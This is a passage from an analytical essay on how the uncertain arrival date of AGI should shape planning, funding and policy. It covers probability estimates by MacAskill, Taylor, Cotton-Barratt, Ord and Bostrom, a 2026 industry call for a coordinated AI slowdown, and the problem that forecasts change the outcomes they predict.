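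To compare timing with control, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of what they call a near-best future, assuming AI does not take over. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in power, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
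|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for the best date are each less than twice their estimates for the worst. But at any given date, Taylor's estimate is three to five times MacAskill's. Most of that gap comes from whether they think the people in power will have good enough values. For the 2027 date, Taylor puts the probability at 57% and MacAskill puts it at 16%. On these figures, the values of whoever controls AI are a larger source of disagreement than timing.

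The figures are rough. Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, and both say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The figures also leave out the risk of AI takeover, which both think is probably higher if AGI comes soon, so the table understates how much the date matters.

The date of AGI matters partly because it is evidence about who will control AGI and how fast AI will improve afterwards. A later AGI is more likely to be Chinese. Forethought also expects slower progress after a later AGI, because whatever makes AI hard to improve before AGI will probably still make it hard to improve afterwards. Someone who already knew who would control AI and how fast it would improve would learn less from the date.

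### Planning for early and late arrival

People who can't know when AGI will arrive still have to divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a formal argument for putting more into early arrival than its probability alone would justify. If nobody has much idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much when the total will be 100 years of work as when it will be 1,000. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to contribute, so each contribution counts for more.

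Cotton-Barratt compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away, using guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses made early arrival only 0.22 times as likely. But work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, since people see nearby problems more clearly, and the late scenario would receive ten times as much work overall. So

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

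and an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival. The guesses varied widely, however. Combining the lowest ones gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and combining the highest gives 153.

He also tried a model in which work done now attracts more people later. This reversed the result, making work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and tentatively concluded that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting.

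In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) recommended spending the next decade mainly on building up people, money and influence, and leaving most of the specialized research until later. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.) He thought research done decades early could be less than a tenth as valuable as research done later, because it might tackle the wrong problem. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away, and if AGI arrives in 2028, it will be only 14 years after his paper.

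Philanthropists face the same choice about when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that following earlier advice to spend just over 1% of the available money each year could achieve up to 40% less than the best schedule.

Preparing for early arrival has drawbacks if AGI comes late. People may never start the slow projects that would have helped most, or may compromise their principles to please leaders who will soon lose power. They may also lose credibility. Cotton-Barratt noted that preparing for an event with a 1% chance will usually look foolish afterwards if the event doesn't happen, even if the 1% was right. A large movement that seemed certain of early AGI could be ignored later, when the danger was real.

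Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may do too much. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He once decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have any effect, but he now considers that decision a mistake. He gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

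That reasoning depends on Ord's timeline. The AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so by its estimate the same book would lose at least that share of its value, and more for each later year in which TED-AI might arrive. Even with his own timeline, Ord guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years to pay off should switch to a quicker one about half the time.

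A group can do some of both. Suppose the foundation splits its money equally between the two programs, and each achieves 70% of its full benefit because the first half of the money pays for the best work. The split is worth 7 if AGI comes early and 2.8 + 8.4 = 11.2 if it comes late. At a 40% chance of early arrival, it is worth 9.5 on average, compared with 7.2 for the slow program alone. The split therefore reduces the value of knowing the timing from 4 units to 1.7. When returns diminish like this, a mixed plan can recover much of what the foundation loses by not knowing when AGI will arrive.

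Individuals usually have to specialize. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on early arrival, and that donors should aim closer to 2035, because new organizations take time to absorb large sums. By their estimates, reducing the risk of takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Leaving aside which date is more likely, someone who could cut that risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore choose to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so there.

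Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should nothing decisive happen that year. Few individual projects could pass both tests, so the advice suits a government or a whole movement better than a doctoral student.

### The date as a choice

Companies and governments can change when AGI arrives, unlike the date of a volcanic eruption, which people can't control. More investment brings AGI forward by paying for more chips and experiments, while safety rules or a pause can delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

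In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he expected progress to seem fast even then (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies and democratic governments, and trying to bring in authoritarian governments too (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that safety measures would slow progress and thought them well worth it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

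A common objection to a slowdown is that rivals will not join it. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, reports the view that commercial pressure will keep models improving, and that China may go ahead if the United States stops. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

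Lifland and colleagues reply that racing may not keep China behind. If an American company trains a SAR soon, they expect China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. They also think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe, so being first would offer little reassurance. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that analysts put too much faith in incentives, since societies have strong norms against many things they are able to do. Such norms exist, but a norm that only one country follows does not resolve the worry about China.

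Delay has drawbacks even if everyone agrees to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would provide medicine that raised this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is 42 expected years.

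Waiting a while may be better than either. With 40 years left on average, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay. Suppose the risk from launching is 50%, and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 45%, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, compared with 50% for launching at once. Waiting keeps raising the chance of survival until the risk is down to about 20%, which takes eight or nine years. If the risk starts at 10%, waiting even one year lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 88.7%.

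Most of Bostrom's calculations also favor a delay of less than ten years, or none. But he acknowledges that counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could justify a much longer delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that waiting leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. Delay therefore reduces the total risk only if AI is a large enough part of it.

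A delay that people choose may also help less than one caused by the difficulty of the problem. If AGI takes until 2045 because AI is hard to improve, it will probably improve slowly afterwards too. If companies could build it in 2028 but governments hold them back until 2045, there is no such reason to expect slow progress. AI might even improve faster once the pause ended, because chipmakers could have produced so many more chips in the meantime. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

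A doctoral student has to treat the arrival date as given, but the American government or a group of leading companies can influence it. In the earlier example, a policy that cut the chance of early arrival from 40% to 20% would raise the slow program's expected value from 7.2 to 9.6. Anyone able to bring about such a change should consider the downsides of delay as well as the current forecast.

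Because a published forecast can itself prompt a pause or attract investment, it is hard to publish one that stays correct.

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if governments slow it down. Suppose also that the chance of governments doing so equals whatever probability a famous forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the true chance becomes 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%, or 30%, and the forecast is too high. Only one number remains correct after people have read it:

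p = (1 − p) × 50% + p × 10%, so p = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%.

Nobody knows how governments and investors would react to a forecast, so a forecaster they take seriously has to predict their behavior as well as the progress of AI.
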